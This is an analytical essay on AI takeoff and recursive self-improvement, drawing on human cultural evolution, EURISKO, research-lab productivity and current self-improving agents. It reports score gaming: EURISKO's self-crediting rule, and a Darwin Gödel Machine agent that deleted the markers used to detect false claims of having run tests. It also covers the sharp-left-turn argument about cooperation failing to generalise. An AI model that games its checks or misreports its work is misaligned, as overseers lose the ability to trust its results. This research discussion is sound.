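Christiano's argument explains why natural selection might have taken so long to produce such a change, and Yudkowsky's gives a reason to think such changes exist. The implications for AI depend largely on whether developers find them early, while their systems are weak and the effect is small, or late, when their systems are powerful.

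Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, examines whether developers would find simple but powerful changes to their AI systems early. He gave only a 30% probability to people continually pursuing all such changes. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks after a critical book appeared in 1969, and he doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. If developers train systems on whatever is easiest to measure, the most useful abilities may also appear as unintended side effects, as they did under natural selection.

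Ngo also considers why culture might have become useful so abruptly. Suppose people copy a skill correctly 90% of the time. On average, the first bad copy comes at the tenth attempt. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. Small, steady improvements in copying can therefore suddenly make it worthwhile to build on what others know. If this is what happened, the jump did not require a change in what selection favoured, and Christiano's explanation accounts for at most part of it. Ngo gave a 40% chance that advanced cultural skills were not very useful to species with weaker minds, and 45% that selection did not favour them directly. He called these figures very rough.

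### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI uses the human jump to forecast a "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities begin to work well far outside the situations it was trained in. Humans landed on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares expects some AI to master physics, bioengineering and psychology in a similar way, without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats.

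He fears that an AI's good behaviour will not extend as far as its abilities. Natural selection gave people hunger and sexual desire because these led to more descendants, but understanding this did not make people try to have as many descendants as possible, and they invented condoms. An AI that had learned to cooperate during training might likewise stop cooperating once it could reason about things its training never covered.

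In a footnote, Soares says that a sharp left turn need not involve recursive self-improvement. Humans don't understand or control their own minds well enough to improve themselves recursively, yet they have left other animals far behind. Soares largely shares Yudkowsky's outlook, but this point makes the protected level look less important, since if a fixed brain can transform the world, an AI with a fixed design might do so too.

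Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human jump had a specific cause that does not apply to AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he starts from how much each animal learns in its lifetime and loses when it dies. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. If culture passed on just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge would still build up about 100,000 times as fast through culture as through genes.

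Both the rate and the fraction are guesses, and an adjustment in a brain may not be comparable to a step in evolution. But even if the fraction were a thousand times smaller, culture would still be about a hundred times as fast as evolution.

According to Pope, AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of splitting it among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. They often start each new model from scratch, but each one usually uses far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing that work would save little computing power.

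This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to repeat the human jump for the same reason humans made it. It doesn't rule out rapid progress. Pope says AI systems could still bring that about by contributing to AI research or by running fast cycles of experiments to gather new data for themselves. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a process many times faster than anything before it.

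Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, objects that Pope describes only part of what culture does. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he says that progress needs people to produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Training on human writing lets an AI take in existing ideas very quickly, but it doesn't by itself let the AI tell which new ideas make sense, or correct its permanent store of knowledge when one turns out to be wrong.

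His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. People built all of mathematics this way, without software to check their proofs, because they could sense which ideas fitted together, and this sense improves with practice. Experiments help in other fields, but someone still has to judge which ones are worth doing.

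Byrnes treats civilization as proof of how far a single learning system can go. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, and no outside engineer enlarged those brains or improved their training. He distinguishes this from AI systems designing better AI systems. The human equivalent of that would have been early humans breeding cleverer descendants, which they did not do. An AI might therefore improve enormously just by learning, even if its underlying algorithm never changed.

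In January 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available models could not yet select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree, though unreleased ones might be starting to. A person who realizes that a belief makes no sense can abandon it permanently, and a scientific community can remove a mistake from its textbooks. Models then could build on a correction within a session, but their permanent knowledge changed only when a company trained them further.

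### Toddlers and apes

If human children far outperformed apes in every kind of thinking, that would be evidence that humans have better general-purpose brains. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks required copying a solution, following someone's gaze or understanding a pointing gesture. The table shows the average share of correct responses.

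| Group | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved a special set of social skills for learning from others, and that these skills later help them get better at everything else. On this view, the crucial change to the brain was the one that let humans acquire culture.

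Critics replied that all the testers were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks. The result also depends on the children's age. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and apes were about equal in the physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead, while the apes had stayed at the level of two-year-olds. Four-year-olds have had two more years of conversation and instruction, but their brains have also continued to develop, so the comparison can't show which put them ahead.

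The tests may also be too crude to reveal differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that macaques and baboons, whose brains are less than half the size of a chimpanzee's, did about as well as apes on most tasks. If a large difference in brain size barely affects the scores, equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees are weak evidence that their brains are equally powerful.

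### Learning a skill in steps

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups could build on what their members had already worked out. They used a puzzle box with three stages, each possible only after the one before. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button to slide it further gave a better one, and turning a dial gave the best.

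Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage, although each group had the box for 30 hours. No capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours. The three- and four-year-old children had two and a half hours, but in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the last stage. The children told each other what to do, copied one another's actions and gave away some of their rewards. Those who received more of this help tended to get further.

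The experiment suggests that teaching and accurate copying matter, but it doesn't prove that they caused the difference. The children had grown up with toys, fastenings and adults who explained things, and the most successful children may have received more help because they were more interested. The box was also simple enough for one clever individual to solve, unlike a smartphone, which no individual could invent.

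More recent studies have narrowed the gap. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups access to a puzzle box and everything needed to operate it. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) found that bees without a demonstrator failed to open a two-step box, but about a third of untrained bees learned to open it by watching a trained bee.

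Apes, and even bees, can therefore learn things from others that they would not have found alone. Humans may differ from them in doing so more accurately and more often. That fits Ngo's point about copying, because a modest difference in accuracy can determine whether a skill is passed on through a few learners or hundreds.

### The size of the group

Kremer's evidence from separated landmasses suggested that larger populations develop better technology, but the landmasses also differed in many other ways. *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013) varied only group size. Volunteers in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 played a computer game in which they made either a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. All players saw how to make both at the start and could then learn from others in their group.

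Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both techniques in use. All the players had ordinary human brains, so the difference came from having more people to learn from. But the game was short, and the researchers chose how much the players could see of each other's work.

Other experiments have given different results. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes, and each new set of participants studied planes from the previous set. Flight distances improved over time when people saw planes from one earlier maker, but not when they saw planes from two or four. People who saw more planes had access to better designs but may have found it harder to remember and copy the best. Extra people seem to help only if learners can pick out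 what is worth copying, the ability Byrnes says Pope leaves out.

Techniques can also improve without anyone understanding them better. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, asked chains of five people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving weights along its spokes. Each person saw some of the previous person's attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later participants understood no better than earlier ones why some wheels were faster. In another version, people could also pass on their theories. Many were wrong or incomplete, and they narrowed what the next person tried.

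### Schooling and intelligence

None of these experiments tested whether culture makes people better at thinking in general. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people to estimate how much schooling raises intelligence test scores. People who score well tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used only studies that dealt with this problem in one of three ways.

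| Method | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| Comparing people with similar scores earlier in life | 1.2 IQ points |
| Comparing people before and after a change in school-leaving laws | 2.1 IQ points |
| Comparing children born just before and after a school-entry cut-off | 5.2 IQ points |

The gains appeared in every broad mental ability tested, and some lasted into old age. The largest estimate comes from children still at school, so part of it may fade. The studies also don't show whether the gains from successive years add up, so multiplying these figures by twelve may not give the effect of twelve years of schooling.

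A higher score also does not necessarily mean a better general ability to learn. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, studied 1,091 people who took intelligence tests at 11 and again at about 70. The results best fitted the idea that education had improved particular skills rather than the general ability common to all the tests.

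Judd and Kievit (2024), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, tested whether extra schooling has a lasting physical effect on the brain. In 1972 Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16, so some people had to stay in school a year longer than others born only months earlier. Brain scans of about 30,000 people, taken decades later, showed no structural difference due to the extra year. Scans can miss fine changes in how neurons connect, and one extra year at 15 is a small part of a childhood, but the result does not support the idea that school changes the brain's structure.

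### Whether culture improves the improver

The answer depends on what we count as doing the improving. If we count the rules by which a brain learns, none of these experiments shows that culture has changed them. Schooling comes closest, but its effects look more like better use of the same brain. Yudkowsky is therefore probably right that these rules stayed roughly constant while civilization grew.

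If the improver is an educated person, culture has improved it a good deal, though each child has to be taught anew. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, as Yudkowsky points out, but almost anyone who has learned long multiplication can do it on paper. Some learned methods also help people produce new knowledge. Someone who knows how to run a controlled experiment can find out things that an equally clever person without the method would miss.

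If the improver is a whole society, there is little doubt that human progress was self-improvement. Better farming produced more people, and writing and printing let more of them learn from one another. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas take this view when they treat societies as thinking systems. Derex and colleagues showed the same effect on a small scale. Larger groups in their experiment were better at finding and keeping improvements, even though no individual brain was better.

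So culture has improved the process that produces further culture, and human power has grown enormously while the brain stayed fixed. This weakens any suggestion that progress must be modest while the protected level stays fixed. Nor is it reassuring about AI, because an AI that learned like a civilization could become very powerful before it rewrote any part of itself.

Human history provides little evidence about how much more a better learning algorithm would add. The change from ape to human brains made culture possible, so its effect can't be measured separately from culture's. Differences between the brains of people today are much smaller, and upbringing and luck also affect what people achieve. Human history is therefore a better guide to an AI that keeps learning with the same algorithm than to one that keeps finding better algorithms.

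## Research groups and programs that improved their own tools

A few research groups, unlike farmers and scribes, set out to speed up invention by building tools that would help them build better tools. Around 1980, one computer program began to revise the rules it used for revising rules. These attempts are closer than farming or writing to what people expect of a self-improving AI. They are also recent enough that we can often see what changed in each round, how it affected the next one and where the process stalled.

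Case histories are useful for working out how a self-improvement loop runs and what can break it, but not for estimating how often such attempts succeed. Nobody has counted the groups that tried, and people mostly remember the ones with a spectacular demonstration or a good story.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

In 1951 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart imagined people working at display screens that gave them access to a vast space of information, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*. Over the next decade he turned this idea into a research programme at the Stanford Research Institute, which funded the first study jointly with the US Air Force. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) proposed a systematic way to make individuals more effective at intellectual work.

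Engelbart saw each worker as part of a larger system that also included language, tools, methods and training. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he thought people were already "augmented" by these things, and that the parts of the system had developed together. He wanted to develop them together deliberately, in quick rounds of building and testing.

Doug Engelbart called his way of speeding up the improvement of tools "bootstrapping". According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, the people who developed his system were also its first users. They tried each new tool in their daily work of building tools, and kept what helped for the next round. If each tool made them better toolmakers, each round would go faster than the last.

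In 1968 Engelbart showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, and also showed hypertext, interactive text and video conferencing. Forty years later, Hanson suggested that Engelbart had come closer than anyone else he knew of to carrying out the plan of UberTool, the imaginary company whose tools improve one another until it can take over most industries. Hanson and Yudkowsky then tried to explain why no such takeover had happened.

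Engelbart understood what computers could do for their users long before most people did, and he led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. He never said that his team might take over the world. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's impression was that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools.

### Small insights and hidden work

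Hanson thinks of tools as forming cycles in which people use one tool to improve a second, the second to improve a third, and the third to improve the first. If the cycle is short and each tool helps a lot with the next, they can all improve quickly for a while. These bursts usually run out, and Hanson counts at most three in history that noticeably changed the growth of the world economy.

Hanson argues that Engelbart had the key ideas but lacked the thousands of small insights that make a tool effective, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen a demonstration of modern software. If Hanson is right, a small team can't get far ahead of the rest of the world, however good its main idea is, because most of the insights it needs will come from outside.

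Yudkowsky's first reaction to the example was "With a mouse?" He took it more seriously after reading part of the 1962 report, but argued in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart's tools did little to improve the thinking that went into making them. Engelbart was right that moving text around on a screen is much easier than retyping a page. But if he overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% becomes 2%. The writer still has to come up with good arguments and good sentences, and a word processor doesn't help with that.

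The same applies to designing software. If the hard part happens in a designer's head, a better screen and keyboard speed up only the easy part. Yudkowsky adds that Engelbart had designed a system for people like himself and had no way to turn other people into Engelbarts. His example of how software usually gets made is the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people had a say in it over more than a year, and the result was a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

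He also works out what would have happened if Engelbart had kept his tools secret. Suppose the first tools make the team 50% more productive, the tools it builds with them add another 10%, and the next set adds a final 1%. The team is then about 67% more productive, which is far too little to overtake the rest of the world if the rest of the world has a thousand times as many brains. The team also buys its computers and electricity from other companies and reads other people's research. If it creates only 1% of the progress it depends on, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up the total by half a percent.

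A day earlier, Yudkowsky had put the advantage of having a computer at about 10%. Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only improvements that people could reinvest in making further tools. He pointed out that some programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor from the 1970s, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind without the mouse.

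The distinction is good, but nobody measured the effect, and Yudkowsky's percentages are all illustrations. The mouse is also a weak example, because computers help people make better computers mainly by simulating circuits, translating code and finding errors, most of which they would do without a mouse.

The case is also a poor test because it ended early, and we don't know what the team would have achieved with another twenty years of funding. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that sponsors would have kept paying even if the tools had been multiplying the team's output. Investors could have moved hundreds of billions of dollars to Warren Buffett once his record was long enough to rule out luck, but they didn't. People who overlook returns like his could easily overlook a research team that had become somewhat better at its job.

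Hanson's and Yudkowsky's explanations both rely on how much the team needed from outsiders, but they have different implications for AI. If small insights have to come from a large community, a company that could run a million AI researchers might have such a community internally, so Hanson's point would count much less against that company than against a team of Engelbart's size. Yudkowsky's explanation implies that an AI could succeed where Engelbart failed if it improved the thinking itself and did most of the work that Engelbart had to leave to others.

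Engelbart's ideas did feed back into the making of computers, but outside his own laboratory. As Yudkowsky puts it, "computer mice did take over the world". They spread over decades, through many companies, as part of ordinary economic growth.

### A compiler that compiles itself

Software can improve itself without a person's involvement. The simplest example is the optimizing compiler, which Yudkowsky describes as a program that can rewrite its own code but gains from doing so only once.

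Suppose some programmers have written an optimizing compiler but have had to translate it with an older and cruder one, so that it works properly but slowly. They can now improve it in two steps:

1. They run the slow version on its own source code. This produces a second version, which makes all the same choices but runs faster.
2. They run the second version on the same source code. Since it makes the same choices, it produces a third version identical to the second.

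Once a compiler has been rebuilt with itself, rebuilding it again produces an identical copy. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this as a test. They build the compiler three times, using each version to build the next, and compare the last two. If these differ, something has gone wrong.

Yudkowsky points out one case in which further rounds could still help. A compiler might have so many optimizations to try that it normally runs out of time, and a faster version would get through more of them. If the first round makes it 20% faster, it can try 20% more optimizations in the second, which brings the total gain to 24%. The third round brings it to 24.8%, and the total never goes above 25%.

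Each gain here is a fifth as large as the one before. If each gain leads to another m times as large, and m is below 1, the total is the first gain divided by (1 − m). With m at 0.9, the same first gain of 20% would eventually lead to a total gain of 200%. The total has no limit only if m is 1 or more.

### EURISKO

EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could change how it searched as well as how fast it ran. It grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat finished at Stanford University in 1976. AM explored elementary mathematics, starting with 115 concepts from set theory. It used a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written in advance, such as looking for extreme examples of anything interesting.

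Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how the program AM started with sets and discovered whole numbers, then addition, multiplication and division, and then prime numbers. It found the primes by looking for numbers with as few divisors as possible. After about 200 discoveries it began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that were both odd and even. The share of its concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to below 10%.

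Lenat thought the problem was that he had written the rules for sets, while AM was now working on numbers. When he added some new rules by hand, the share of good concepts rose slightly. AM could not find such rules for itself, and Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* calls this its ultimate limitation. So Lenat began work on EURISKO, which stored its rules in the same form as any other concept and could therefore apply rules to rules.

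The program kept ranked lists of tasks. It took a task from the top, applied the relevant rules, and recorded how long they ran and whether they produced anything useful. Each concept and rule also had a numerical "worth", which went up or down with its results.

Lenat's *EURISKO* gives an example of how the program of that name revised its own rules. One general rule was to try a more general version of anything that had often worked. A rule called H12 had often worked, so EURISKO made a copy of it and changed an "and" in its conditions to an "or". EURISKO considered the copy much more often than the original, but the copy was useful no more often, and EURISKO deleted it. The program then produced several new rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried them all and kept two. One of these was never to replace "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions.

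In EURISKO, a mistake in one round changed how the program searched in later rounds, which never happens when a compiler compiles itself. Yudkowsky calls EURISKO "more recursive than either humans or natural selection".

The program's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Most players entered about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. After some 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO had settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. EURISKO won the American championship in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game. The organizers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982. Some of what it had learned still applied, including a rule that the best design is usually near an extreme but not at it.

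Lenat did much of the work himself. He went through the results every morning, deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the 1981 win. He also says that most of the winning ideas were loopholes in the game's rules and had little to do with real ships. The game suited the program unusually well, because the program could find out within half an hour whether a new fleet was better than the old one.

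EURISKO's results in elementary mathematics were more mixed. In about 500 hours, it found 200 new concepts that Lenat considered interesting, 11 of which were useful new rules. One was to look for a fast way to calculate a function's inverse before using it even once. Lenat thought the program would have run better with this rule from the start. But EURISKO found no powerful new rules specific to sets or numbers.

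EURISKO could also edit some of its own code. It could sometimes replace a test for equality with a faster one, and this occasionally improved the program, though most such changes were useless or introduced errors. Every change it made to the code that controlled its main loop caused a bug.

One new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat watched it closely and found that all it did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced something valuable. This was hard to prevent because the rules could access all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the program could not modify. In Yudkowsky's terms, Lenat had to add a protected level to stop the program from counting worthless changes as improvements.

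### Why EURISKO ran dry

Yudkowsky says that EURISKO stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. It changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules, so it lacked the insight that lets people skip most bad options. Lenat's 1983 report describes a program that did well in Traveller and chip design and badly in some other fields, but it mentions no general halt. Lenat intended to continue with chips but moved on soon afterwards, and EURISKO never led to a series of ever better programs.

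Lenat blamed many of the difficulties on how the program stored its rules. At first, each rule had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and some blocks were more than a page long. A small change to a long piece of code nearly always breaks it. Over six years, Lenat and his colleagues split the blocks into shorter pieces, reducing the average length from 60 lines to 3. The program's changes began to produce useful rules only after this work.

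AM had run into a version of the same problem, in which its own success made its concepts harder to improve. Its first concepts took a line or two of code, so a random change often produced something meaningful. Later concepts were built from earlier ones and took half a page, and random changes to them were mostly worthless. EURISKO could reduce the problem a little, since it invented a new category of short piece for about every seven rules it found, but people had done most of the reorganizing.

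Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) offers a second explanation, based on rebuilding parts of both programs. He argues that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use each new concept to form the next. The rule that led AM to numbers did not allow this. It replaced everything in a list with the same symbol, so that any two lists of the same length became identical, and Lenat named the results "numbers". AM never used the rule again, because it worked by finding differences in the structure of lists and had just removed them.

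If a program does meet this condition, the number of possible concepts grows very quickly. A hundred concepts can form up to 10,000 ordered pairs, and those pairs can be combined into up to 100 million further pairs. A rule for choosing among them that works well enough in the first round may be useless in the third, so the program has to get better at choosing just to maintain its pace.

Lenat came to believe that his programs contained too little knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, argues that programs do difficult tasks well mainly because of the specific knowledge they contain, and that researchers already understood methods of reasoning well enough.

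Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky believed that facts achieve nothing without the hidden algorithms brains use to handle them, so he thought Lenat was wasting his time. Cyc continued for decades without producing a general intelligence. That counts against the idea that enough hand-written facts would solve the problem, but it doesn't show that EURISKO knew enough.

People can now investigate this directly by running EURISKO without Lenat's daily corrections and recording how soon it stops producing useful rules. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes how the original files turned up in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system in November 2023. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 explains how to run the program on a modern computer.

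### Invention as a profession

Industrial research laboratories were a much larger and far more successful attempt to improve the means of improvement. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention". German dye companies began hiring teams of chemists in the 1870s, and Thomas Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876. General Electric set up a research laboratory in 1900, and the telephone company AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925. Surveys by the US National Research Council found about 2,800 scientists and engineers doing research for American manufacturers in 1921 and about 46,000 in 1946.

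Profits from the corporate laboratories' earlier inventions paid for more researchers, and the inventions became equipment for further research. The transistor, which physicists at Bell Labs built in 1947, made better computers possible, and engineers used those computers to design better electronics. This cycle continued in large part because the laboratories earned money for the companies that owned them, whereas Engelbart depended on sponsors who could lose interest.

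AT&T began licensing the transistor to other companies in 1952, while it was facing an antitrust suit, and firms such as Texas Instruments and Sony soon built businesses on it. Bell Labs was probably the closest twentieth-century candidate for UberTool, with its thousands of researchers, a steady income and an invention that improved the tools of research. But its owner, AT&T, had strong legal reasons not to keep the transistor to itself, so it is impossible to know how far ahead Bell Labs could have got by doing so.

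### More researchers, steady growth

Economic growth did not accelerate as the research profession expanded, though it should have if professional research had been a strongly self-reinforcing process. Several economic models from around 1990 implied that the growth rate would rise in proportion to the number of researchers. Charles Jones tested this in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, to nearly a million. According to those models, growth of 2% a year should have risen to 10%, but it had not risen at all.

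Jones concluded that steady growth requires more and more researchers, which his equation for ideas expresses with an exponent b below 1. Growth would probably have slowed without the extra researchers. But this large, deliberate and well-funded improvement in the means of invention had only kept progress going at the old rate.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied particular industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold rise in research effort comes from this study. The table shows what that figure implies, with the number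 of researchers in 1971 set to 1.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip | 35% a year | 35% a year |
| Time to double | 2 years | 2 years |
| Researchers | 1 unit | 18 units |
| Growth per unit of researchers | 35 points | 1.9 points |
| Research needed for one doubling | 2 unit-years | 36 unit-years |

Productivity fell by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and his colleagues found declines in most of the other areas they examined, including crops and new drugs. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while each researcher's contribution to the growth rate has fallen by a factor of 41.

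These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. The last of 21 doublings added about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first and took 18 times as much research, so each researcher added roughly 58,000 times as many. Percentages are the better measure for Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own chips, because doubling their thinking speed takes a chip twice as powerful. Percentages are less obviously the right measure for a field in which a fixed amount of progress is worth the same whenever it arrives.

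The count of researchers also leaves out their tools. By 2014, engineers were designing chips with software that nobody had in 1971, on far more powerful computers. If we suppose that this made each of them five times as productive, then the task had become 90 times as hard. Chip design is one of the clearest feedback loops in industry, because its product is also its main tool. Yet for more than forty years the feedback was too weak to keep up with the rising difficulty, and companies had to make up the rest by hiring. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that giving Intel's engineers newer computers would hardly have changed how fast chips improved.

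### Researchers of fixed ability

Those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that Jones and Bloom measured human researchers of fixed ability. Companies could hire more people, train them for longer and buy them better equipment, but they could not hire anyone with a better-designed brain. This reply applies Yudkowsky's argument about the protected level to laboratories.

The reply is correct about what the studies measured. Some of the decline also comes from having many people work at once, which a few very fast researchers might avoid. If the exponent is 0.75, as in the illustration of the equation for ideas, 18 times as many people get only about nine times as much done. On that assumption, half of the eighteenfold rise reflects duplicated work rather than harder problems.

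Better researchers would still start from the same hard problems, and they would make faster progress only if their ability grew more quickly than the difficulty of the problems. We can't judge from the records of human laboratories whether that is likely, because the number of researchers and the quality of their tools changed a great deal while the design of the researchers themselves stayed the same.

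## AI systems that help build better AI

The engineers who kept Moore's law going had better computers every year but the same kind of brain. AI companies now give part of their research to AI systems, which they replace with better ones every few months. The design of part of the research workforce therefore keeps improving, along with its tools.

Whether present AI resembles a civilization doing research or a mind editing its own code depends on what it changes. One classification, modelled on the ways humans became more capable, sorts recursive improvement into three forms:

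- Genetic improvement changes an AI's design, including its program code, the method of training it and the chips it runs on. The human counterpart is biological evolution.
- Cultural improvement adds to the stock of things that AI systems can learn from or use, such as data, tools, notes and proofs.
- Cooperative improvement divides work among many agents and uses the effort saved to support more agents and finer specialization. Farming did this for people by freeing some of them to do other work.

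For the past ten thousand years, human progress has come almost entirely from culture and cooperation, because genes change slowly. Hanson's precedents of farming and industry are examples of that kind of progress, whereas Yudkowsky's forecast was about changes to an AI's design. Anyone can edit a program in minutes, so design improvements could matter far more for AI than genetic changes have for people.

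### Programs that rewrite programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. People supply a starting program and a way to score it. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes.

One of AlphaEvolve's results was a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another made part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini had helped to train its successors, but a 1% saving is a weak feedback loop, like Yudkowsky's bonds that pay too little interest to buy many more. AlphaEvolve also did not change its own search method.

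The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, is a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own "harness", the code that lets the agent's language model read files, edit them and check its work. The system runs each new version of the agent on a set of programming tests. Versions that still work go into an archive, and any of them can be the starting point for later ones.

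After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports, up from 20% at the start. An agent that is better at programming should also be better at rewriting its own program. In support of this, the researchers found that progress was slower when the original agent made all the changes.

The gains depended on tests that people had written, and an agent can raise its score without getting better. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have run tests that they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims. EURISKO's credit-claiming rule also raised its score without getting better.

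### Testing the improver

A higher test score doesn't show that an agent has become better at producing further improvements. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving AI, make the distinction with a short equation:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is whatever the system changes in round k, Φ is the feedback it uses, and I is the procedure that proposes changes and decides which to keep (the improver). If I stays the same, X can improve for many rounds without recursion. The process becomes recursive when the system also revises I and uses the revised version in later rounds.

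A revised improver may be no better than the old one. Researchers can test this by giving both the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. Liu and colleagues describe two systems tested this way.

MetaRSI-v1 can update the policies that govern its changes to data, harness and model. In the second round of improvement, the updated improver gained 7.2 points, nearly half again as much as the original's 4.9. Over five rounds it gained 26.2 points, about a quarter more than the original's 20.7. But the gains per round shrank with both improvers, so the process looks more like a compiler running out of optimizations than the start of an intelligence explosion. The comparison leaves out the resources used to update the improver.

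AIDE² improves an AI research agent by repeatedly rewriting it. The system produced a better research agent, but when its developers used that agent as the improver, there was no sign that it was better than the original at making research agents. After three runs of 50 steps each, one improver had reached a score of about 0.780 and the other 0.782.

Other work suggests that an agent can have one of the two skills without the other. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, chooses which agents to develop by estimating how good their descendants will be, because an agent's own score doesn't reliably predict this. Hyperagents (2026) makes both the agents and the procedure that writes them editable. Its developers measure such a procedure by how much better its chosen successor is after a fixed number of attempts.

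These experiments are small, and most keep the underlying language model fixed. They show that an AI can revise its own improver and sometimes benefit, but none shows gains that grow from round to round.

### The part that nobody can edit by hand

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the fixed language model does most of the reasoning. It is therefore a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense, and the harness is closer to a person's notebook and working habits. AIDE² partly matches Yudkowsky's 2008 example of an AI that replaces its own memory algorithm, because it changes how a research agent stores and searches its earlier results. But those records are outside the model, and the model's own memory mechanism stays the same.

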